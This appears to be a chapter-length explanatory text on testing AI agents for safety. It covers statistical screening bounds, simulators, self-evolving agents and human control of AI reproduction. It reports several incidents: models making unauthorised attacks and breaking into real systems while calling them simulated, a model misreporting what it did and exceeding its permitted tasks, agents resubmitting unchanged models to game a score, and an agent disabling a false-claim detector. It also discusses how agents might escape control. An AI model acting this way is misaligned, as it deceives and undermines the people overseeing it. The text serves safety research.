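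They also predicted whether each student's average would be above 3.0, using five definitions of fairness. Given a reasonable amount of data, their algorithms reliably enforced all five with little loss of accuracy. Two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition.

The other main experiment used reinforcement learning to adjust how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. Too much insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low. Thomas and colleagues simulated a patient's metabolism and required that, with high probability, a new policy would not cause more low blood sugar than the current one.

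The standard algorithm used for comparison estimated the effects of new policies from days on which the patient followed the current one. It used importance sampling, which gives more weight to days when the current policy happened to produce doses that the new policy would be more likely to produce. Its reward penalised low blood sugar, but it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it found improvements with between one and five months of data.

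This result supports adding a screen even when the score already includes a penalty. It doesn't show that the insulin policy is ready for patients, and Thomas and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of principle. The limit is also relative to the current policy, so if that policy often causes low blood sugar, the new one may too.

Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The sorting program that returned an empty list shows that this exclusion is serious. A screen that counted numbers out of order would find none in any trial, so more trials would only make the designer more confident in a useless program.

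### How many trials are enough

To calculate the upper bound, Thomas and colleagues' strictest algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality:

upper bound = observed average + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of independent episodes in the test, and b is the difference between the largest and smallest values one episode can produce. If each episode scores 1 when the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, b is 1. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

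Suppose the limit is 5% and an agent breaks the rule in 10 of 1,000 episodes. The upper bound is 0.01 + √(3.00 / 2,000), or 4.9%, so the agent passes. If it breaks the rule in 5 of 500 episodes, its observed rate is still 1%, but the bound is 6.5%, so the agent fails.

| Episodes | Violations | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 5 | 6.5% | 2.1% |
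| 500 | 0 | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 2.2% | 0.1% |

With Hoeffding's inequality, no agent can meet the 5% limit in a 500-episode test, because the upper bound is 5.5% even if the agent commits no violations. A test of 1,000 episodes allows at most 11 violations. An agent with a true violation rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, would fail that test about 30% of the time. The bound is this loose because the inequality holds for any measure with a known range, such as the cost of the damage in each episode.

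When each episode is scored only as containing a violation or not, the designer can use the exact binomial bound in the last column. This bound is the highest violation rate at which a test would still produce as few violations as were observed, or fewer, at least 5% of the time. With this bound, an agent can pass a 1,000-episode test with up to 38 violations.

Thomas and colleagues use the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms that rely on approximate bounds, such as those from Student's t-test. These bounds need less data, but they can be badly wrong for rare events. If an agent has no violations in 20 episodes, the sample has no variation, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the violation rate, while the exact binomial bound is 14%.

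An agent with no failures in 3,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The next section discusses this problem for rare catastrophes.

The episodes also have to be independent. If a designer tests a robot 100 times in each of ten buildings, and its behaviour depends almost entirely on the building, the 1,000 episodes provide little more information than ten would. Ten episodes without a violation only show that the violation rate is probably below 26%.

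### Testing until something passes

The guarantee covers one candidate and one test. Suppose a developer tests 20 unsafe agents, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This is close to what the exact binomial test allows. An agent that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has about a 4% chance of passing the 1,000-episode version. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality is much stricter here than its stated confidence implies, and the same agent would pass it less than once in a billion tries. Repeated testing is therefore most dangerous with sharper tests, such as the exact binomial, which developers are more likely to use.

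New test data alone doesn't solve the problem, since the 64% figure already assumes a fresh test for each candidate. If the developer instead repeats the same test, adjusting the agent after each failure, the agent may gradually become suited to those particular cases. The developer then needs both fresh data and a stricter threshold.

The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, each test uses a δ of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of passing any unsafe agent below 5%. The number of episodes needed per test grows slowly with the number of candidates. In Hoeffding's formula, ln(1/0.0025) is exactly twice ln(1/0.05), so testing 20 candidates takes twice as many episodes per test as testing one, for the same margin of error. Testing 1,000 candidates takes 3.3 times as many.

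A developer who doesn't know how many candidates there will be can use 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the next, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 5%. The developer can also use one screen to choose a candidate and a second, with new data, to confirm the choice. In the example, the chance that an unsafe agent passes both is 64% × 5%, or 3.2%. If the candidate fails the second screen, the data from that screen is no longer new for later candidates.

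Restarting training until a run passes has the same flaw, and the flaw is worse when safe agents are rare. Suppose 2% of runs produce a safe agent, and the screen passes 70% of safe agents and 5% of unsafe ones. In 1,000 runs, about 14 safe agents and 49 unsafe ones pass, so 78% of those that pass are unsafe. If half the runs produced safe agents, about 7% of those that pass would be unsafe. Before restarting many times, the developer should find out why so many runs fail.

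AI systems that do research have also tried to exploit repeated tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents propose ways to repair misbehaving models and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score through random variation. One resubmission of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard. The scoring program could remove the incentive by detecting unchanged models and averaging all the results for each.

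### From the simulator to the real robot

A bound on an agent's violation rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the designer tests a robot in a simulator, the bound describes its behaviour there, and more simulated episodes won't correct errors in the simulator's physics.

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, compared a four-legged robot's performance in simulation and in reality. They evolved its gait in simulation, scoring each candidate by how far it walked in ten seconds, then tried the best one on the real robot. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1.29 metres in simulation and 0.41 metres in reality. The simulator modelled how feet slip on the floor inaccurately, and it was less reliable for unstable gaits, in which small errors quickly grow.

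The gait depended on only two numbers, so the researchers could map the possible gaits in detail. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. Some gaits scored well only in simulation, but many covered more than 0.9 metres in both. So the simulator was accurate for some good gaits, and the researchers needed a way to find them during the search.

Their transferability method learns to predict where the simulator is accurate. The program evolves 40 gaits at a time for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, it picks the gait that differs most from the others, runs it on the real robot, and compares the real movement with the simulated movement. From about ten such trials, it learns to predict how closely the two will match for any gait, based on the simulated distance, the robot's average height and its final heading. It then selects for both simulated distance and predicted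 accuracy. At the end, the researchers choose the fastest gait whose predicted accuracy is above a threshold.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a gait found this way covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. It was slower than the best possible gait, which Mouret and colleagues estimated would cover about 1.5 metres. But the method did better than both evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials and making small adjustments to a simulated gait after transfer.

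Adding noise to the simulator, as Jakobi proposed, can also stop agents from relying on its errors. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy. Their method avoids that choice, but it requires real-world trials during the search, which may be unacceptable if an untested agent could hurt someone.

A few real trials can show which simulated results to trust. They can't establish a low violation rate by themselves, because ten real trials without a violation still allow a rate of up to 26%. The designer would need many simulated episodes to estimate the rate, and enough real ones to check that the simulator is accurate for the behaviour being screened for. A simulator that predicts walking distance well might still be wrong about collisions.

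Researchers have also extended Seldonian algorithms to some cases where the conditions of use differ from those in the test data. UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* mentions algorithms that train on data from one city and remain fair in another with different demographics. Others allow for an environment that changes over time, or for training data that someone has deliberately corrupted. These algorithms' guarantees presumably depend on knowing something about how the conditions can differ.

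### Models that recognise a test

A robot behaves differently in a simulator only where the simulated conditions differ from real ones. A language model, however, can sometimes tell from a task's wording that it is being tested, and this can change what it does.

Suppose a model recognises 95% of test episodes and behaves perfectly in them, but breaks a rule in 20% of the others. In 1,000 test episodes, it would break the rule about ten times and pass the earlier screen with an upper bound of 4.9% on its rate of rule-breaking. In real use, if it never mistook a real task for a test, it would break the rule 20% of the time. A longer test would estimate the rate in test episodes more precisely, but the developer needs to know the rate in real use.

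Ofria's digital organisms passed his test in much the same way, by not replicating when they received its fixed inputs. Drawing test cases from the same source as real tasks, as Ofria eventually did, makes a test harder to recognise. Dangerous behaviour is harder to test this way, because developers can't let a model attack a real company to see whether it would.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

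Anthropic replayed parts of that incident with altered evidence. When it was clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that misbehaves in a simulation would behave well in reality, even if it says it is acting only because the setting is simulated.

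Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this serious. None of them had combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real or simulated with a task that the model could not solve within its permitted scope. When Anthropic then built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

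The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% is hard to apply to real use, because the models might behave better on a real system or might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the result and describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use as an open research problem.

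The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same uncertainty when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of attempts. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 took fewer tests. Astra sometimes continued even when its instructions ruled out any target not on a list. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and acknowledged that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have affected its behaviour. It still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which seems right, since the instructions applied in the simulation too.

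A developer can at least report results separately for episodes where the model's output mentions being tested and episodes where it doesn't. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the overall rate, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the output doesn't always mention what influenced the model's behaviour.

### When an agent fails

If an agent fails screening, the developer can reject it, rerun the test or the training, or try to repair it. Rejecting it is easiest when an older agent can keep doing the job. If there is none, someone has to compare the harm the new agent might do with the harm of having no agent.

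A developer can reasonably rerun the test after finding a fault in it, such as a broken simulator, but not just because the result was disappointing. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 30% chance of failing the 1,000-episode Hoeffding test, and a developer might be tempted to test it again. Planning a longer test from the start would be better. With 2,000 episodes, the limit would be 45 violations, and an agent with the same 1% rate would almost certainly pass.

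Rerunning the training produces a new candidate, which the developer should count when correcting the threshold. A rerun can help if the first run was unlucky, but if the score still rewards the bad behaviour, the next run is likely to produce it again.

#### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests, it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions.

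Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. If OpenAI had added up scores for performance and conduct, the gain in performance might have hidden the decline in conduct. OpenAI instead rejected the model for its conduct, which is closer to applying a threshold for conduct alone.

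The evidence behind the decision is mostly private. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Outsiders therefore can't judge how large the decline was or how much of it could be chance. Comparison with the predecessor is also a modest standard, given how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the British tests.

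As well as rejecting the release, OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends. If OpenAI used the same two evaluations to guide the repair and to approve the result, a pass would be weak evidence that the problem was fixed.

A screen before public release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can also block a model from internal use.

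#### Checking a repair on unseen tests

Developers have begun to automate repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some failures to refuse harmful requests in language models. In their August study, Chen and colleagues covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and reward hacking, and stated more clearly which tests guided the repairs and which did not.

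For each failure, five Claude agents worked in parallel on a small language model for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tested each method with about 30 minutes of training. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure, and improvement on each was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these improvements, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The program rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

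Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These figures probably overstate the improvement because they come from the benchmarks that guided the search. Chen and colleagues make this point about their comparison with human researchers, where the agents' figure was the best score among roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average.

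The researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For each of the ten failures, the top method on its leaderboard beat the unrepaired model on the hidden benchmark. Repairs guided by only one benchmark did not generalise in this way, which suggests that developers should measure a failure in several ways before trying to fix it.

Chen and colleagues ran further tests on the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark. Because they had used that benchmark to choose the method, it was no longer an independent test, so they used Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations with a model to draw out misconduct. The repaired models did better than the originals in almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

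The main repairs passed unseen tests, but the evidence is weaker for the model closest to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri also guided the search for repairs, this score can't show how well the repair would do on a different kind of test. The researchers did reject repairs that made the model more likely to recognise a test or refuse harmless requests, which removes two easy ways to improve the score.

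The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later, narrower title is more accurate. The agents need a benchmark, so they can't repair a failure that nobody can measure yet. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

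## Agents that go on changing after release

A screen tests one version of an agent, and the developer's upper bound on misbehaviour applies only to that version. Suppose a customer-service assistant passes its screen and, once in use, starts keeping notes on which answers customers liked. A month later it consults several hundred notes that did not exist during the test, which may change its behaviour.

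Researchers call agents that change themselves in this way self-evolving. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides such an agent into four parts: the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the steps one or more agents follow to handle a task). After each task, an update rule can change any of these parts, using the record of what the agent did and the feedback it received. Designers choose the rule to improve performance, so it may not preserve the behaviour that the screen measured.

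The Price equation also applies to a single agent that changes after release. The agent has no rivals, so the selection term is zero, and any change in its behaviour comes through the mutation term, which is the difference between a version and its successor. Mutations in the earlier examples were random copying errors, but here each change is an attempt to do the task better. Behaviour can still get steadily worse without any competition between agents.

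### Four routes to misconduct

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. They looked for it in existing systems, testing each of the four routes separately.

An agent can become less safe when further training changes its weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a language model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters all became less safe after this training. In a repeat with two of the models, tested every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. Two of the four were base models, which presumably had little safety training to lose. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to follow instructions also became less safe after training on planning tasks generated by a language model. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful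 instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

Memory can have a similar effect while the weights stay the same. The researchers let a coding agent based on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder work on software faults for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. They asked it to write malicious programs before it had any memories and again afterwards. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

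In a second memory experiment, seven models received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the rating each action had earned. They then acted against the interests of the user or the company in an average of 71.8% of new cases, for example by offering refunds nobody had requested. They never did so without the records. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand for 40 cases, so the figure measures how readily models copy a shortcut that earned good ratings, not how often such shortcuts arise in use. One did arise in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved consistently until it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and by round 60 its conduct had collapsed.

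To test how agents make and reuse tools, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool, and in the second it could reuse that tool in a setting where a security flaw would matter. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. The experiment has no earlier measurement for comparison, so it shows that agents reuse their own flawed tools, but not that they became less careful. The agents were also poor at judging other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time.

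Finally, they let a program called AFlow search for a better workflow for coding tasks, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of malicious requests that the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at each task and chose the best. But the selection step favoured more detailed programs, and a more detailed malicious program tends to be more harmful.

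#### How much the remedies recovered

Most of the remedies Shao and colleagues tried were additions to a prompt. The researchers told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, and the prompt for the workflow's selection step included an instruction to pay attention to safety.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
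| Memory of coding strategies | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory of rated cases | Harmful choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

After self-training had changed one model's weights, a short round of safety training raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before self-training.

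The largest improvement came from telling agents to assess a project's safety before turning it into a tool. Refusals of malicious projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for one model and from 2.7% to 68.5% for another. The agents still let through nearly a third of the malicious projects, and a developer would also need to know how many harmless projects they now reject. Stronger remedies may recover more of the agents' earlier conduct than these first attempts did, but reminding an agent to be careful is clearly not enough to restore it.

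### When the experience is harmless

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that memory can weaken safety even when every stored lesson is harmless, unlike the customer-service agent's lesson about refunds. They tested agents built on seven language models with fixed weights. The agents collected experience from ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household. For each new task, they retrieved three stored items and added them to the prompt. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. The table shows how often four of the models carried these out.

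| Model | Browser tasks, before | Browser tasks, after | Household tasks, before | Household tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The browser test has only 100 tasks, so Claude's rise amounts to six tasks and could be due to chance. However, all seven models got worse on all three benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

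Longer prompts can also make models less reliable, so the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks originally, 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the retrieved experience. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the experience.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the stored lessons describe how to complete tasks but give almost no guidance on when to stop. In one example, an agent retrieved advice to find and activate key objects and to break a task into steps. It was then told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, and it planned to do so. Retrieving more lessons at a time made such behaviour more common.

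Some of the lost safety had come from inability rather than good judgement. The researchers examined household tasks in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, to better formatting. Without the memory, the agent had failed to produce a usable plan. Any improvement in its abilities might also have made its response unsafe.

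Filtering out bad examples can't solve this problem, because there are none to remove. The agents also didn't recover by themselves. In a run of more than 800 steps, one Qwen model's rate of carrying out harmful tasks rose from about 52% to over 55% and stayed high.

The researchers also added records of 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memory. When these records showed only how the agents had completed the tasks, safety kept getting worse. Records of refusals, alone or mixed with records of completed tasks, largely prevented the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A memory full of refusals seems to make an agent hesitate in general, just as one full of completed tasks makes it act. Developers who use this remedy should therefore test for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful actions.

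### An agent that edits its own code

In these experiments, designers decided which part of the agent could change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent more freedom by letting it edit the program that controls it. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

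The system starts with one agent, which combines a fixed language model with tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose a new feature, and edit its code to add it.
3. Test the resulting agent on coding tasks, using more tasks if it does well.
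4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on one coding benchmark, compared with 20% for the original. The archive helped because a low-scoring version could still have excellent descendants. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, a poor change made later improvements harder.

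Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit and restricted network access. Agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and the researchers monitored the changes to the code. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour.

These safeguards limit what a bad agent can do, but the fourth step does little to keep such an agent out of the archive, because it checks only whether the agent works. The best agents could also have acquired a weakness that a coding benchmark wouldn't reveal. One improvement the system discovered was to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. This is much like the workflow that made Shao and colleagues' agents more willing to write malicious programs.

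#### Rewarding fewer false claims

The language model sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, such as by reporting results of tests it had never run. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to breed agents that made fewer such claims. One line of descent made real but incomplete progress. Another quickly produced an agent that got a perfect score without solving the problem. It had made a change that stopped the detector of false claims from working, although its instructions ruled this out.

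The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and such cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the scoring code therefore helps, but an agent can still cheat if it controls the records used for scoring. The archive also let the researchers trace the perfect score to a particular edit.

Later systems give agents more control over how they change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. Testing between versions comes too late for such an agent, because the changed version is already acting. The developer has to rely on a sandbox and a monitor until the task ends, and then decide whether the agent may keep the changes.

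### Controlling what later versions inherit

These results suggest three safeguards for an agent that keeps changing. The developer can repeat the screen at every inherited change, keep earlier versions that can be restored, and let people decide which versions to copy. A change is inherited if later tasks or copies will use it, which includes a saved note or tool but not a temporary file that the agent deletes. Shao and colleagues recommend similar measures in a deployment checklist, along with an unalterable log of changes.

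#### Repeating the screen

The main difficulty in screening every change is the number of episodes it takes. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a week and a screen takes 1,000 episodes. If the agent saves something after every task, screening each change would take 1,000 times as many episodes as the work itself. The developer could hold back a week's changes and test them together, which would add only 10% to the week's episodes. The agent keeps using the last approved version in the meantime, so improvements arrive up to a week late.

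If a batch fails, the developer may not know which change was responsible. If only one of 64 changes is harmful, the developer can find it in six more screens by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. If the harm comes from many changes together, as it did with the harmless memories, the developer has to discard or reduce the whole batch.

The screen should cover the whole agent, because a sound component can be unsafe in a new setting. In the tool experiment, 65.5% of cases were unsafe. The tool itself was faulty in 34.5% of all cases, and in the other 31% the agent used a sound tool unsafely, for example by omitting a security check. Even a perfect inspection of each new tool would therefore have missed nearly half of the unsafe cases. Shao and colleagues suggest a second check whenever an agent reuses a tool, but did not test this.

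Each version also needs to meet the original standard, not just match its predecessor. The Qwen model that became about 3 percentage points less safe over 800 steps changed by an average of less than 0.1 points every 20 steps. A comparison between neighbouring versions would almost certainly miss such a small change. Repeated screens also give unsafe versions more chances to pass by luck, so the developer needs the stricter thresholds described in the previous section.

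#### Keeping versions that can be restored

Saving old versions of an agent usually takes little storage. A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a copy of an agent's notes or code usually takes far less. The developer has to save the agent's parts together, since an old workflow may not work with new tools. The developer should also practise restoring them before an emergency.

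Restoring an earlier version doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The customer-service agent would stop granting unreasonable refunds, but the company would not get its money back. The developer must also know which version to restore. The last version that passed is a good choice if the agent's behaviour worsened suddenly. If it worsened slowly, that version may already be much worse than the original, but going back further discards more useful learning.

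If an agent has shared a faulty tool with 50 others, restoring the first agent leaves 50 copies in use. To find them, the developer needs a record of where each inherited part came from and where it went, like the ancestry records that help with monitoring.

#### Letting people decide what is copied

A person who reviews a change can ask questions that the screen does not cover, such as why a coding agent needs access to a payment system. Reviewing every change may be manageable when changes are infrequent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day. But no one could read every note that thousands of assistants save, so people would have to review samples, summaries and the changes that affect permissions or safety rules.

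Reviewers will miss faults that aren't visible in the code. The workflow that chose the best of three attempts looked like an ordinary improvement, and someone who approved it for its higher coding score would have approved a harmful change. In Harris's model, selection by human evaluators also favours agents that deceive them. Human approval is therefore more useful when reviewers have independent test results and don't rely on the agent's description of the change.

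The authority to approve copies matters only if agents can't make them without approval. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) worried that physical robots that reproduce using 3D printers and automated assembly might multiply until they exhausted local resources, evolve harmful ways of doing their tasks, or come to dominate people by outperforming them. They proposed letting robots reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit the number of new robots, test each one before release, and stop reproduction with a kill switch.

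Eiben and colleagues also suggested using simulations to predict the course of evolution and building safe goals into the robots. They accepted that accurate prediction is not currently possible. They also accepted that built-in goals can evolve, so they wanted every newly built robot to be checked to make sure it still had them.

Eiben and colleagues then considered how robots might evolve to escape these controls. They thought it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the facility, and people could make this harder by controlling the supply of an essential component. More realistically, robots might stop sharing data about their behaviour, so each would need a recorder like an aircraft's. Robots might also exploit people's emotions and moral judgements. For example, someone who had become fond of the robots might hesitate to use the kill switch.

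A central facility is a stronger safeguard for robots than for software. Building another robot requires motors, batteries and a factory, whereas copying a program requires only a computer and permission to use it. The equivalent safeguard for software is to control the accounts, passwords and computing power that an agent would need to start another copy of itself.

### Domesticated or wild

How urgently developers need such controls depends on how close AI systems are to evolving without human direction. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about such evolution in a 2026 paper in PNAS. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem"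 scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A laboratory that copies its best coding agents is a breeder, while programs that spread across the internet by finding computers to run on would form an ecosystem.

The authors expect AI to evolve faster than living things because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. Their main recommendation, according to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that AI reproduction must remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Stuff's account of the paper adds that controlling AI reproduction as breeders do makes a catastrophe less likely, but that an AI could still escape and run wild.

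The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a letter called *Domesticated, Not Feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks the authors overstate how close it is. The systems described above largely support his view. The Darwin Gödel Machine varied its own code, but a program written by its designers chose the parents and ran the copies. Companies likewise decide which models to train, sell and withdraw. Such agents are more like farm animals than wild ones, because people can stop breeding from them.

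Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

A calculation supports this argument. Suppose a trait makes an agent fail disastrously in one task out of 100,000, and the breeder tests every agent on 1,000 tasks and destroys any that fails. Only about 1% of the agents with the trait fail during the test. Suppose the trait also improves performance, so that agents with it would leave 1.05 offspring for every 1 left by the others. After the test removes some of them, they still leave about 1.04. If the trait started in 1% of the population, it would spread to about a third after 100 generations, even though the breeder destroyed every agent that failed the test.

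More testing helps, but ruling out such rare failures takes very many trials, and an agent that keeps changing may have been replaced before the trials end. Breeders can also reduce this danger without first seeing a failure, by limiting what any agent can damage or by examining its internal workings for signs of the trait. So the argument is a good reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone, but it does not show that controlled breeding is bound to fail.

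Müller and colleagues also think that domestication may not last. Boudry suggested that deception comes from training, not evolution, but Müller and colleagues reply that a deceptive agent gains power over people either way, and might use it to acquire the ability to reproduce with variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this copying did not yet result from evolution. Copying is also only one ingredient of evolution.

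The remaining disagreement is largely about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This rule is much more demanding because it does not allow a measure's burden to be weighed against the probability that the measure will be needed. The Rio principle is enough to justify keeping ancestry records and denying agents the means to copy themselves, since both are small burdens compared with an uncontrolled spread, but it gives weaker support to measures that would halt useful research.

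Even domesticated agents can acquire undesirable behaviour. The agents that learned to give unwanted refunds or write malicious programs did so under full human control, so developers need the screens and saved versions even if Boudry is right about domestication.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but argue that regulators can't enforce it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether a system:

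- creates new instances of itself
- passes on lasting changes, such as prompts, memories or code
- produces variation, for example by rewriting or merging its parts
- faces selection, whether by benchmarks, customers or survival
- has access to outside resources, such as browsers, cloud computing or robots

Developers of high-impact agents would keep ancestry records for every inherited part, including reward models. They would digitally sign each variant and be able to revoke it. Release would require safeguards such as sandboxed execution, independent logs of risky actions and shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations. Agents could not acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision.

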